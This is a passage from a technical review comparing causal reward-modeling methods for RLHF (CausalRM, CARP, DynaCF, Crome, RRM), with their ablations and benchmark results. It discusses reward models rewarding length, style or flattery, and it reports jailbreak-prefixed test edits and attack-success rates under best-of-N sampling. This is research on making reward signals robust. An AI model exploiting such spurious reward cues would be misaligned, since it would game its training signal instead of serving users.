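| $\mathrm{KL}_c$ | How far $z^c$ is from pure noise | Drop information that does not help predict the labels | 0.001 |
| $\mathrm{KL}_{nc}$ | How far $z^{nc}$ is from pure noise | Keep $z^{nc}$ from growing without limit | 0.001 |
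| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ | Error in rebuilding $h$ from $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$ together | Keep the split from losing information | 0.001 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ | Preference loss of a second head that reads only $z^{nc}$ | Detect label information left in $z^{nc}$ | 0.05 |

The minus sign before the loss of the second head, the adversary, applies only to the rest of the network. Training changes the adversary's weights so that it predicts the labels better, and changes the layers that produce $z^{nc}$ so that it predicts them worse. A gradient reversal layer, from Ganin and Lempitsky's 2015 work on domain adaptation, does both in one training step. It passes $z^{nc}$ to the adversary unchanged, but when training works backwards from the loss to find how each weight should change, it multiplies the result by −1 before it reaches the encoder.

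Suppose one number in $z^{nc}$ tracks length, and the longer answer wins 80% of pairs. The adversary can then lower its loss from 0.69 to 0.50, as in the token-counting example. The reversed signal changes the encoder until that number no longer predicts which answer won and the adversary's loss returns to 0.69.

### Where the spurious feature goes

The adversary cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a causal one, since both predict the label. It removes length from $z^{nc}$ because length is correlated with preference. Reconstructing $h$ still requires length, and including it in $z^c$ lowers the preference loss, while the KL terms penalise it equally in either place. The objective therefore favours putting length in $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. The information it pushes into $z^{nc}$ is unrelated to the labels and would have done little harm anyway.

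The graph has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues want the reward to be independent of $z^{nc}$, but deleting the arrow does not achieve this because both sets of factors come from the same text, which leaves the path $z^{nc} \leftarrow \text{text} \rightarrow z^c \rightarrow r$ open. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that nothing guarantees their factors match the true causes of preference.

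Even so, CausalRM reduced the biases it was tested on. In the planted-phrase test, the phrase appears only in the chosen answer in 64% of training pairs and only in the rejected answer in 4%, so the objective encourages the model to keep it. CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy compared with training on clean data, while the ordinary model lost 11.4. On mathematics, the standard deviation of average reward across length groups was 0.03 with the adversary and 0.13 without it. The length test used only chosen answers and compared group averages, so it is a weaker check than changing an answer's length.

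The table shows percent accuracy when the researchers removed one part at a time. "Other sets" are test sets from sources not used in training.

| Version | Mathematics | Mathematics, other sets | Planted phrase | Planted phrase, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| Full CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |
| No split (one compressed representation) | 66.1 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 |
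| No adversary | 67.0 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 57.2 |
| No reconstruction | 68.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 58.6 |
| No KL term on $z^c$ | 67.3 | 81.1 | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| No KL term on $z^{nc}$ | 64.0 | 81.6 | 63.9 | 59.0 |
| No KL terms | 60.4 | 74.6 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

Splitting the representation without the adversary performed about as well as not splitting it. Removing the KL term on $z^{nc}$ hurt performance more than removing any other single term, although $z^{nc}$ is not an input to the reward head. That term and the adversary can affect the reward only through the reconstruction term or through the language model that produces $h$. Removing reconstruction hurt relatively little, which suggests that the effect comes through the language model. The reversed signal may weaken easily detected cues such as length in $h$, before the split. This would explain why the method works despite its objective, but it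 would also mean that the method does not work by separating causal from non-causal factors. Blocking the reversed signal before it reaches the language model would test this.

The adversary matters more once a policy optimises the reward. On the main mathematics test sets, the starting model answered 66.9% of problems correctly. PPO training raised this to 67.8% with the ordinary reward model and 74.0% with CausalRM. With the unsplit version it fell to 48.0%, although that reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs was less than two points below the ordinary model's.

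### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a good answer reveals what the prompt asked for. In their causal graph, the prompt contains an intention $W$. The intention and an artifact $Z$ produce the answer, and $Z$ is independent of both the prompt and $W$. They assume that the answer's embedding is a sum, $f(W) + g(Z)$. Their method, CARP, does not require anyone to name the artifact.

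A decoder learns to reconstruct the prompt's embedding from the answer. The training set has 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different large language models, so that style varies while the intention stays the same. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding as a long list of features with most set to zero, converts each answer to a code $u(y)$ with 192 active features. A linear layer then maps this code to an estimate of the prompt's embedding $e(x)$. The score for an answer is the squared error:

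$$s(x,y) = \|\hat{L}\,u(y) + \hat{b} - e(x)\|^2$$

A lower score means that the answer reveals more of the prompt. The researchers prove that, with enough data, the decoder approaches an ideal one that ignores artifacts, apart from an error that occurs when artifacts change which features are active. Averaging over many answers cancels the artifacts in the decoder's weights but not those in a new answer, so the bound for a new answer includes a term proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{D + \log(1/\eta)}$ that does not shrink with more data. Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the artifacts, $D$ is the number of features and $1-\eta$ is the confidence level. The score is therefore nearly independent of artifacts only if their effect is small.

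The assumption that artifacts are independent of the prompt often fails too. Requests for steps tend to produce numbered lists, so a decoder can use the numbering to infer that the prompt asked for steps. An answer that agrees with a user's mistaken suggestion also repeats part of the prompt, so it could score higher.

### Is a more revealing answer a better one?

Lu and colleagues tested the score on 300 preference pairs, 100 each for helpfulness, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each chosen answer to be longer or more flattering without changing its facts. The original had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases, so the score usually detected the padding or flattery.

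The score did not detect quality. The chosen answer had a lower error than the rejected one in 48.7% of pairs, which is chance level. Lu and colleagues consider this a strength, because a score unrelated to human labels cannot copy the labellers' biases. That is plausible for matters of taste, but the mathematics pairs come from RewardBench 2, where the rejected answers are wrong. The score favoured the correct answer in only 47 of 100 of these pairs, and a wrong solution reveals the equation as well as a correct one does. The researchers acknowledge that the score may reward answers that are on topic but false.

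An alternative decoder that used ordinary embeddings instead of the sparse code preferred the chosen answer to the rejected one in 60.0% of pairs. The researchers kept the sparse version because their target on this test was 50% and because the alternative was worse at rejecting rewrites, which it did 74.7% of the time.

The assumption is backwards for harmful requests, because a refusal reveals little of the prompt and an answer that gives the instructions reveals nearly all of it. The researchers therefore switch the score off for pairs in which the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than $\tau = 0.005$, which make up about 7% of the training data. With $\tau = 1$, which effectively removes the threshold, their 2-billion-parameter reward model scored 65.7% on RewardBench's Safety category, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary model. Its average over the four categories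 was also 5.8 points lower. With $\tau = 0.005$, it was still 4.2 points below the ordinary model on Safety, but its average was 1.1 points higher.

### How the score enters training

The score changes the preference loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,\delta\big), \qquad \delta = s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)$$

with $k$ set to 64,000 for the 9-billion-parameter model. How strongly a pair pulls the two rewards apart depends on $1 - \sigma(m + k\delta)$, where $m$ is the chosen answer's current lead. In one of the researchers' examples, about whether tacos are Mexican, the original answer had an error of 0.7713 and the padded one 0.7767. If the training pairs are on the same scale, which the threshold of 0.005 also suggests, typical differences are a few thousandths. The table shows the pull on a pair whose answers currently have equal rewards.

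| $\delta$ | $k\delta$ | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | −64 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 64 | 0.00 |
| Above 0.005 | Switched off | 0.50 |

At these values CARP works mainly as a filter. After a first pass over the data with the ordinary loss, the model learns at full strength from pairs in which the chosen answer reveals more of the prompt and learns almost nothing from most of the others.

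Lu and colleagues describe the effect differently, proving that the best reward under the new loss is the ordinary reward minus $k\,s(x,y)$. With $k$ this large, the score would dominate that reward, and the reward model would perform near chance because the score does not distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. The trained 9B model ranked 86.8% of RewardBench pairs correctly, so training must have stopped far from the optimum in the proof.

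The ordinary 9B model ranked 83.2% correctly. Most of the gain came from Reasoning, which rose from 82.9% to 89.9%, and Chat-Hard, which rose from 63.4% to 68.9%, while Chat and Safety fell slightly. The researchers chose $k$ by its results on the same benchmark, which probably overstates the gain, although accuracy also rose steadily as they increased $k$ from 4,000 to 64,000. Reasoning's position as the most improved category is surprising because the score picked correct mathematical answers at chance level. Training with the scores shuffled among pairs would show whether the improvement comes from what the prompt was meant to capture or from giving some pairs much more influence on training.

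In a rewriting test that gives better evidence about bias, GPT-4o-mini lengthened an answer and then shortened the result. The ordinary 9B model's preferences between the two versions split about 75 to 25, while CARP's split 52 to 48. CARP also preferred the on-topic version to a longer one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model. In best-of-8 selection, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

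### DynaCF: less weight for pairs that depend on shortcuts

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly weights each pair using edited copies of the chosen answer. Before training, hand-written rules produce up to four copies of most answers and up to six for code. The rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and shorten chosen answers that are much longer than the rejected ones. The rules for mathematics preserve equations, and those for code preserve the program's logic.

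During training, the current reward model scores the chosen answer, the rejected answer and the copies. Let $m$ be the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, and $m_j$ the lead after edit $j$. The sensitivity of the pair and its weight in the ordinary preference loss are

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big(|m - m_j| + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[m_j < 0]\Big), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $K$ is the number of usable copies and $\mu$ is an extra charge for each edit that reverses the preference. If the chosen answer leads by 1.5, and by 1.2 and 0.9 after two edits, the average change is 0.45 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.55. A pair without usable copies keeps its full weight. The weights have to count as constants when the model updates, because otherwise it could lower its loss by becoming more sensitive to the edits. The published algorithm leaves this step implicit.

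The causal assumption is that the edits are counterfactuals that change only presentation, not quality. The rules for these edits therefore specify the spurious features in advance, although Liu, Miao and colleagues contrast their method with approaches that rely on predefined ones. Their method is new in that it uses the model's current behaviour to determine how much each feature matters. It does not correct a bias that has no rule, such as siding with a mistaken user.

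### A correction that weakens with the bias

Take the length-only model again, in which the longer answer wins 60% of pairs and gets a lead of 0.41. Suppose that shortening the longer answer removes its lead $b$ completely. The pairs won by the longer answer then have a weight of $1 - b$. Those won by the shorter answer have nothing to shorten and keep a weight of 1, so training settles where

$$b = \ln\frac{0.6\,(1-b)}{0.4} \approx 0.19$$

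The bias falls by about half and then stops falling, because the weights recover as the model becomes less sensitive. Real reward models use more than length, but the same feedback applies to them.

The results fit this pattern. The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench, whose Hard items put the better answer in the plainer style. With Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, DynaCF raised accuracy on Hard items from 41.3% to 50.0% and barely changed accuracy on Easy items, which went from 91.3% to 91.1%. A model that ignored style would have only a small gap between the two. DynaCF narrowed the gap from 50 points to 41, and from 40.5 to 36 with the 8-billion-parameter version. It avoided the heavy loss on Easy items that *Patterning in Practice* found when it reweighted by length alone, but most of the preference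 for style remained.

Recomputing the weights throughout training raised the 4B model's average accuracy on RM-Bench to 73.1%, from 69.0% with ordinary training. Computing them only once lowered accuracy, to 66.4% when done before training and 67.7% when done after a short warm-up. Liu, Miao and colleagues explain that a model has not yet developed its shortcuts at the start, so early scores identify the wrong pairs. Fixed weights would also keep discounting a pair after the model had stopped depending on its style. The extra scoring added about 12% overhead to training.

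DynaCF checks its edits mainly by token overlap. An edited conversational answer must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, and an edited mathematical answer must share at least 85% and preserve every number. An edit can pass the conversational check and still delete a useful warning or explanation. A good reward model should then lower the answer's score, but DynaCF would treat this correct drop as evidence of a shortcut and reduce the pair's weight. The method also edits only chosen answers, so it misses shortcuts that raise the score of a rejected answer, as the researchers acknowledge.

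They also tried training on the edited copies, with a loss that ranks each copy above the rejected answer. This lowered RM-Bench accuracy from 73.1% to 72.6% at a small weight and to 71.8% at a larger one. The model can satisfy that loss while still giving the polished version a higher reward than the edited one. Training on a tie between the chosen answer and its edited copy would penalise the difference directly, but the researchers did not include this in their comparison.

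## How the methods compare on shared tests

Most papers that introduce these methods compare them mainly with an ordinary reward model trained for the same paper, and these baselines differ. Ordinary models built on Gemma-2-9b-it averaged 80.6% on RewardBench in RRM's paper, 81.2% in Crome's and 83.1% in CARP's. This spread is as large as some of the reported gains, so gains from different papers cannot be ranked against each other. The useful evidence comes from experiments that train several methods on the same data. In the largest of these, Srivastava and colleagues trained Crome, RRM and ordinary models on the same preference pairs.

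### Crome and RRM on RewardBench

They trained on UltraFeedback, which has roughly 60,000 pairs. They built a pairwise ranking model and a Bradley-Terry model from each of Gemma-2-9B-IT, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows accuracy in percent for the models built from Gemma-2-9B-IT, averaged over three training runs.

| Type | Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
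|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 | 81.22 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 | 82.54 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 | 87.84 |
| Bradley-Terry | Ordinary | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 | 79.14 |
| Bradley-Terry | RRM | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 | 83.46 |
| Bradley-Terry | Crome | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 | 85.46 |

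Among the pairwise models, Crome's average is 5.3 points above RRM's. Both averages varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so chance does not explain the gap. The next table gives Crome's score minus RRM's in all six settings.

| Base model | Type | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | Pairwise | +0.42 | +1.25 | +12.44 | +7.12 | +5.30 |
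| Gemma 9B | Bradley-Terry | −0.93 | −3.32 | +10.92 | +1.35 | +2.00 |
| Qwen 7B | Pairwise | −0.84 | −3.07 | +6.96 | +1.40 | +1.11 |
| Qwen 7B | Bradley-Terry | −1.11 | −0.99 | +6.49 | +6.05 | +2.61 |
| Gemma 2B | Pairwise | −1.95 | +6.25 | +7.50 | +6.04 | +4.46 |
| Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | −2.23 | +4.28 | +9.93 | +10.03 | +5.50 |

Crome has a higher average than RRM in all six settings and leads by at least 6 points in Safety. It trails RRM in three of the six on Chat-Hard, even though ignoring spurious features should help most there, because the wrong answers in that category are polished. The researchers trained the Qwen and 2B models only once, so the smaller differences in those rows may be due to chance.

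The ICLR paper's abstract reports gains of up to 5.3 points on average, 12.4 in Safety and 7.1 in Reasoning. These figures come from the first row of the table and are not the largest in it. The June 2025 preprint by Srivastava and colleagues reported 5.4, 13.2 and 7.2, which match a single pair of training runs still listed in the ICLR appendix. The three-run averages are more reliable.

The ordinary models are a weaker baseline than they appear, and part of the gain over them may come from longer training. Every model trained for one pass over its data in batches of 256, so an ordinary model received about 230 weight updates, while RRM, with about 230,000 examples, received about 900. The ordinary 2B pairwise model averaged 53.75%, barely above guessing, but the same base model reached 71.01% in RRM's paper when trained on more than ten times as many pairs.

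The comparison between Crome and RRM is fairer, because their training sets were about the same size. The amount of data does not explain Crome's lead. RRM's average stayed at about 82.5% when Srivastava and colleagues gave it 50% more examples, and Crome still averaged 85.95% when they cut its data by a third.

### How much depends on the data and the oracle

A second set of runs used 20,000 pairs from Skywork's public preference data instead of UltraFeedback. Averaged over the four categories, the ordinary model scores 85.4%, RRM 88.6% and Crome 90.4%. Crome's lead over RRM shrinks to 1.8 points on average and 1.2 points in Safety.

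An ordinary model trained on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs averaged 78.7%, so better data alone added 6.6 points overall. That gain is larger than Crome's lead over RRM on UltraFeedback. The better data added 13 points in Safety. A reward model evidently learns little about safety from UltraFeedback, and Crome's rewrites seem to supply much of what is missing.

That knowledge probably comes from the oracle LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In RewardBench's Safety category, where Crome gained most over RRM, the reward model trained on Gemini's rewrites scored 86.96%, about level with the 86.28% Gemini scored when judging the pairs directly. On average the trained model beat its oracle by 2.9 points, which the researchers take as proof that Crome does more than pass on the oracle's preferences. The result does show that the trained model isn't merely copying the oracle. But that model also learned from UltraFeedback's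 labels, and the oracle judged without rubrics or special instructions, which may understate its ability.

The rerun with a weaker oracle, Gemma-3-27B-IT, also suggests that the oracle affects the results. Crome's RewardBench average fell to 85.15%, halving its lead over RRM, and its Chat-Hard score of 68.75% was below RRM's 72.04%. But the researchers reasonably take the rerun as evidence that the method works even with a modest oracle.

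### Edits that should not change the ranking

reWordBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a reward model still ranks two answers correctly after an edit that leaves their quality unchanged. It applies 28 such edits to RewardBench items. Some are mechanical, such as adding quotation marks, a random web address or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise through paraphrasing, translation into Spanish and back, or typing errors. A third group targets one domain, for example by renaming the variables in a program or by placing a known jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safety training, before a harmful request.

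Wu and colleagues had not released the data, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper with advice from its authors. They report on 23 edits and used GPT-4o for paraphrases and translations, where the original used other models. Their scores can therefore be compared with one another but not with the original paper's.

| Type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 59.97 | 64.68 | 72.71 |
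| Bradley-Terry | 61.48 | 65.69 | 69.81 |

Crome leads RRM by 8.0 points on the pairwise scores. Elsewhere, the paper reports this lead as 9.1 points, based on a single run, and as 7.02 points, which matches none of its tables.

Three of the four jailbreak edits account for most of Crome's lead over RRM. In the run with the 9.1-point gap, Crome beat RRM by 50.7, 50.1 and 28.0 points on these edits, which together contribute 5.6 of the 9.1 points. The median gain over all 23 edits is also 5.6 points. Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM on one edit, which pastes the losing program after the winning one. A good reward model should ignore the pasted code, which never runs because the winning function has already returned.

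A model can score well on edited pairs because it is robust to the edits or because it ranks the unedited pairs well. To separate the two, the researchers computed how much accuracy each model lost relative to RewardBench. The pairwise models lost 21.75% (ordinary), 21.54% (RRM) and 19.78% (Crome), and the Bradley-Terry models lost 19.75%, 20.77% and 18.82%, in the same order. By this measure, RRM is no more robust than an ordinary model, and Crome is only slightly more robust. Crome already had most of its reWordBench advantage on the original items.

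All three models have similar accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, with 74.55% for the ordinary pairwise model, 75.20% for RRM and 74.02% for Crome. Crome's small deficit is not concerning, because a model that gives up a shortcut should lose a little accuracy on data where the shortcut works. But a developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the training data would see no reason to use Crome.

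### When the right answer is shorter

In 1,105 RewardBench pairs, the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The ordinary pairwise model ranked 65.25% of these pairs correctly, RRM 68.60% and Crome 83.08%. Raising the minimum gap to 100 tokens leaves 761 pairs, and the scores are almost the same.

The category scores imply that all three models scored in the low nineties on the remaining pairs, so nearly all of Crome's lead comes from pairs with a short correct answer. A reduced length bias would produce this pattern, but so would a better grasp of safety, because a refusal is usually shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with. The paper doesn't break the 1,105 pairs down by category. RRM, which was designed to remove length as a cue, gained only 3 points on them.

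### RewardBench 2

On the newer benchmark by Malik and colleagues, where most items have one right answer among four, Crome's lead over RRM is 1.6 points.

| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.74 | 33.75 | 63.93 | 54.89 | 58.59 | 77.94 | 57.97 |
| RRM | 55.79 | 37.50 | 66.12 | 57.33 | 75.15 | 79.90 | 61.97 |
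| Crome | 65.26 | 31.87 | 61.75 | 66.67 | 73.94 | 81.86 | 63.56 |

Crome is best on factual accuracy and safety, and worst of the three on mathematics and on following precise instructions. The last two subsets have fewer than 200 questions each, so Crome trails RRM by only eight or nine answers in each. Even so, Crome's 7-point lead in RewardBench's Reasoning category did not carry over to the new mathematics questions. RRM's main gain, 16.6 points over the ordinary model, is in Focus, which tests whether answers stay on the subject of the prompt. Pairing prompts with answers to other prompts, as RRM does in training, teaches a model to do this.

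### Choosing among sampled answers

For the best-of-N test, Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-IT write N answers to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. They compared the answers one at a time, keeping the winner of each comparison. GPT-4 then compared Crome's final pick with another reward model's.

| N | Crome's wins against ordinary (%) | Crome's wins against RRM (%) | Crome's share of decided comparisons, against ordinary (%) | Crome's share of decided comparisons, against RRM (%) |
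|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1 | 28.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| 8 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| 32 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 67.2 | 67.4 |

Crome's win rate rises with N, but so does its opponent's, because ties fall from about 58% of comparisons to about 33%. At every N, Crome won 66% or 67% of the comparisons that GPT-4 decided. The researchers present the best-of-N results as evidence that Crome is robust to rare spurious features, which turn up more often among many candidates. If such features increasingly misled the other reward models, Crome's share of the decided comparisons should have grown with N.

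Crome beat RRM and the ordinary model by the same margin, so RRM was probably no better than the ordinary model here. The win rates are not adjusted for GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

On GSM8K, Crome picked correct answers more often than the other two models as N increased to 16. The paper shows these results only in a plot with an axis marked from 85% to 89%, so the gaps are at most a few percentage points.

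The safety results are less encouraging. WildGuardTest contains both harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives attack success, the percentage of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer.

| N | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.76 | 32.47 | 32.18 |
| 8 | 38.49 | 38.24 | 36.42 |
| 32 | 42.11 | 41.70 | 39.39 |

Attack success rose with N for all three reward models. A reward model that reliably ranked refusals above harmful answers would lower it as N grew, since a larger sample is more likely to include a refusal. Between N = 2 and N = 32, Crome's rate rose by 7.2 points, compared with 9.3 for the ordinary model and 9.2 for RRM. Safety therefore still declined with Crome, though more slowly, despite its score of 87% in RewardBench's Safety category. The researchers describe this as a significant improvement in safety. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 5.8%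 and 7.6% for all three models.

### Training policies on the rewards

The same team trained Gemma-2-9B-IT with three rounds of DPO. In each round the policy wrote four answers to every prompt, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. The table shows results on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
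| Ordinary | 52.4 | 77.7 | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5 | 38.5 | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2 | 79.6 | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9 | 78.5 | 3,445 |

Crome's policy has the best length-controlled win rate, 3.7 points above RRM's. With 805 instructions, that gap is suggestive but not conclusive. None of the gains came with much shorter answers. Crome's policy wrote answers 4% shorter than the ordinary policy's, and RRM's were 6% longer. In RRM's own paper, its policy's answers were 29% shorter.

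ODIN's results vary even more between papers. Compared with an ordinary reward model, it raised the policy's length-controlled win rate by 14.8 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but lowered it by 10.9 points here and by 6.8 points when Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B. It shortened answers by between a third and a half in all three cases, but whether the answers also improve depends on the rest of the setup. The three experiments differ in base model, training data and opponent, so it is unclear which of these matters.

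### RRM in other hands

Three teams have trained RRM and reported its RewardBench scores next to those of an ordinary reward model, so we can see which of its gains recur. They are the RRM team, the Crome team, and Lu and colleagues, who used RRM as a baseline for CARP. The table shows RRM's RewardBench accuracy minus that of the ordinary model in the same experiment, in percentage points.

| Paper and training data | Base model | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
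|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, 700,000 mixed pairs | Gemma 9B, pairwise | +14.03 | +5.36 | −3.96 | +3.54 |
| RRM, 700,000 mixed pairs | Gemma 2B, pairwise | +6.47 | +0.01 | −2.22 | +1.24 |
| Crome, UltraFeedback | Gemma 9B, pairwise | +7.41 | −2.78 | +1.39 | +1.32 |
| Crome, UltraFeedback | Gemma 9B, Bradley-Terry | +10.30 | +3.83 | +3.18 | +4.32 |
| Crome, UltraFeedback | Qwen 7B, pairwise | +11.95 | +1.28 | +2.18 | +3.86 |
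| Crome, UltraFeedback | Qwen 7B, Bradley-Terry | +13.38 | +4.39 | +3.27 | +5.47 |
| Crome, UltraFeedback | Gemma 2B, pairwise | +10.42 | +5.61 | +32.64 | +12.48 |
| Crome, UltraFeedback | Gemma 2B, Bradley-Terry | +11.07 | −0.13 | −5.92 | +1.43 |
| Crome, 20,000 Skywork pairs | Gemma 9B | +6.91 | +1.49 | +3.40 | +3.23 |
| CARP, 70,000 mixed pairs | Gemma 9B, Bradley-Terry | +4.61 | −8.78 | +8.52 | +1.29 |
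| CARP, 70,000 mixed pairs | Gemma 2B, Bradley-Terry | +2.42 | −14.32 | +13.34 | +0.01 |

Chat-Hard scores improved in all eleven comparisons. This is the best-replicated result for any of the methods, and the one RRM's causal argument predicts. Safety and Reasoning scores did not change consistently. With the 9B pairwise model, Safety rose and Reasoning fell in RRM's paper, but the reverse happened in Crome's.

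Different training data is an obvious possible explanation, since UltraFeedback is only one of the sources in RRM's mixture, but the CARP experiments suggest it isn't the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues randomly sampled 70,000 pairs from a 700,000-pair public mixture, apparently the same one Liu and colleagues used, and still found large losses in Safety and large gains in Reasoning.

Differences in how much training the models had could explain the Reasoning results. In RRM's paper, the ordinary 9B model already scored 94.58% on Reasoning, while the ordinary models trained on 60,000 and 70,000 pairs scored 85.88% and 82.88%. RRM's added pairs lengthen training, which should help a model that has had too little. For a model that has had enough, the only remaining effect may be the harm from treating correct and faulty solutions as equal under unrelated prompts. The 2B Bradley-Terry model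 trained on UltraFeedback does not fit this explanation, because its Reasoning score fell even though it started at only 79.34%.

The losses in Safety in the CARP experiments may be partly due to how the researchers handled ties. They assumed the Bradley-Terry model cannot express ties, so they replaced RRM's tie loss with the squared difference between the two rewards. The slope of the squared difference keeps growing with the gap, while the slope of the usual tie loss never exceeds 0.5, so their loss pushes large differences toward zero much more strongly. This would weaken any general preference for refusals, since RRM's data often labels a refusal and an unsafe answer as equal under a third prompt.

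With this version of RRM as the baseline, CARP's average was 1.0 points higher at 9B and 1.1 points higher at 2B. With every pair weighted equally, CARP led by 0.9 points at 9B and trailed by 1.0 at 2B. The two methods performed about equally on this benchmark.

### Full reinforcement learning

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* compares CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and two existing methods, InfoRM and GoalRM, and includes policies trained with PPO. InfoRM compresses the reward model's representation without splitting it, and GoalRM trains the representation to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. On mathematics preference pairs, CausalRM scored 70.1%, GoalRM 68.3% and the ordinary model 67.9%. In the planted-phrase test, CausalRM scored 70.6%, InfoRM 66.8% and GoalRM 62.2%. CausalRM's designers ran all of these baselines, so the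 comparison may favor their method.

The same paper shows that accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide to how well a policy performs after reinforcement learning. After PPO on the mathematics data, the policy trained with GoalRM solved 72.5% of the main test problems, 4.7 points more than the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, although the two reward models' accuracies on preference pairs were within half a point of each other. CausalRM's policy was only 1.5 points ahead of GoalRM's on these problems and 1.1 points ahead on the other mathematics sets.

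In open-ended dialogue, with the language model Qwen3-Max as judge, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy, lost 12.1%, and tied the rest. It won 42.3% and lost 16.1% against GoalRM's policy.

A reward model's RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence of how a policy would fare under PPO, and none of the experiments above ran PPO against RRM or Crome. For their policy experiments, Srivastava and colleagues used only best-of-N and DPO, as Liu and colleagues had. None of these experiments compared CRM with RRM or Crome, and every Crome result comes from the team that designed it. These comparisons draw only on papers already named, without a wider search for replications, so others may exist.
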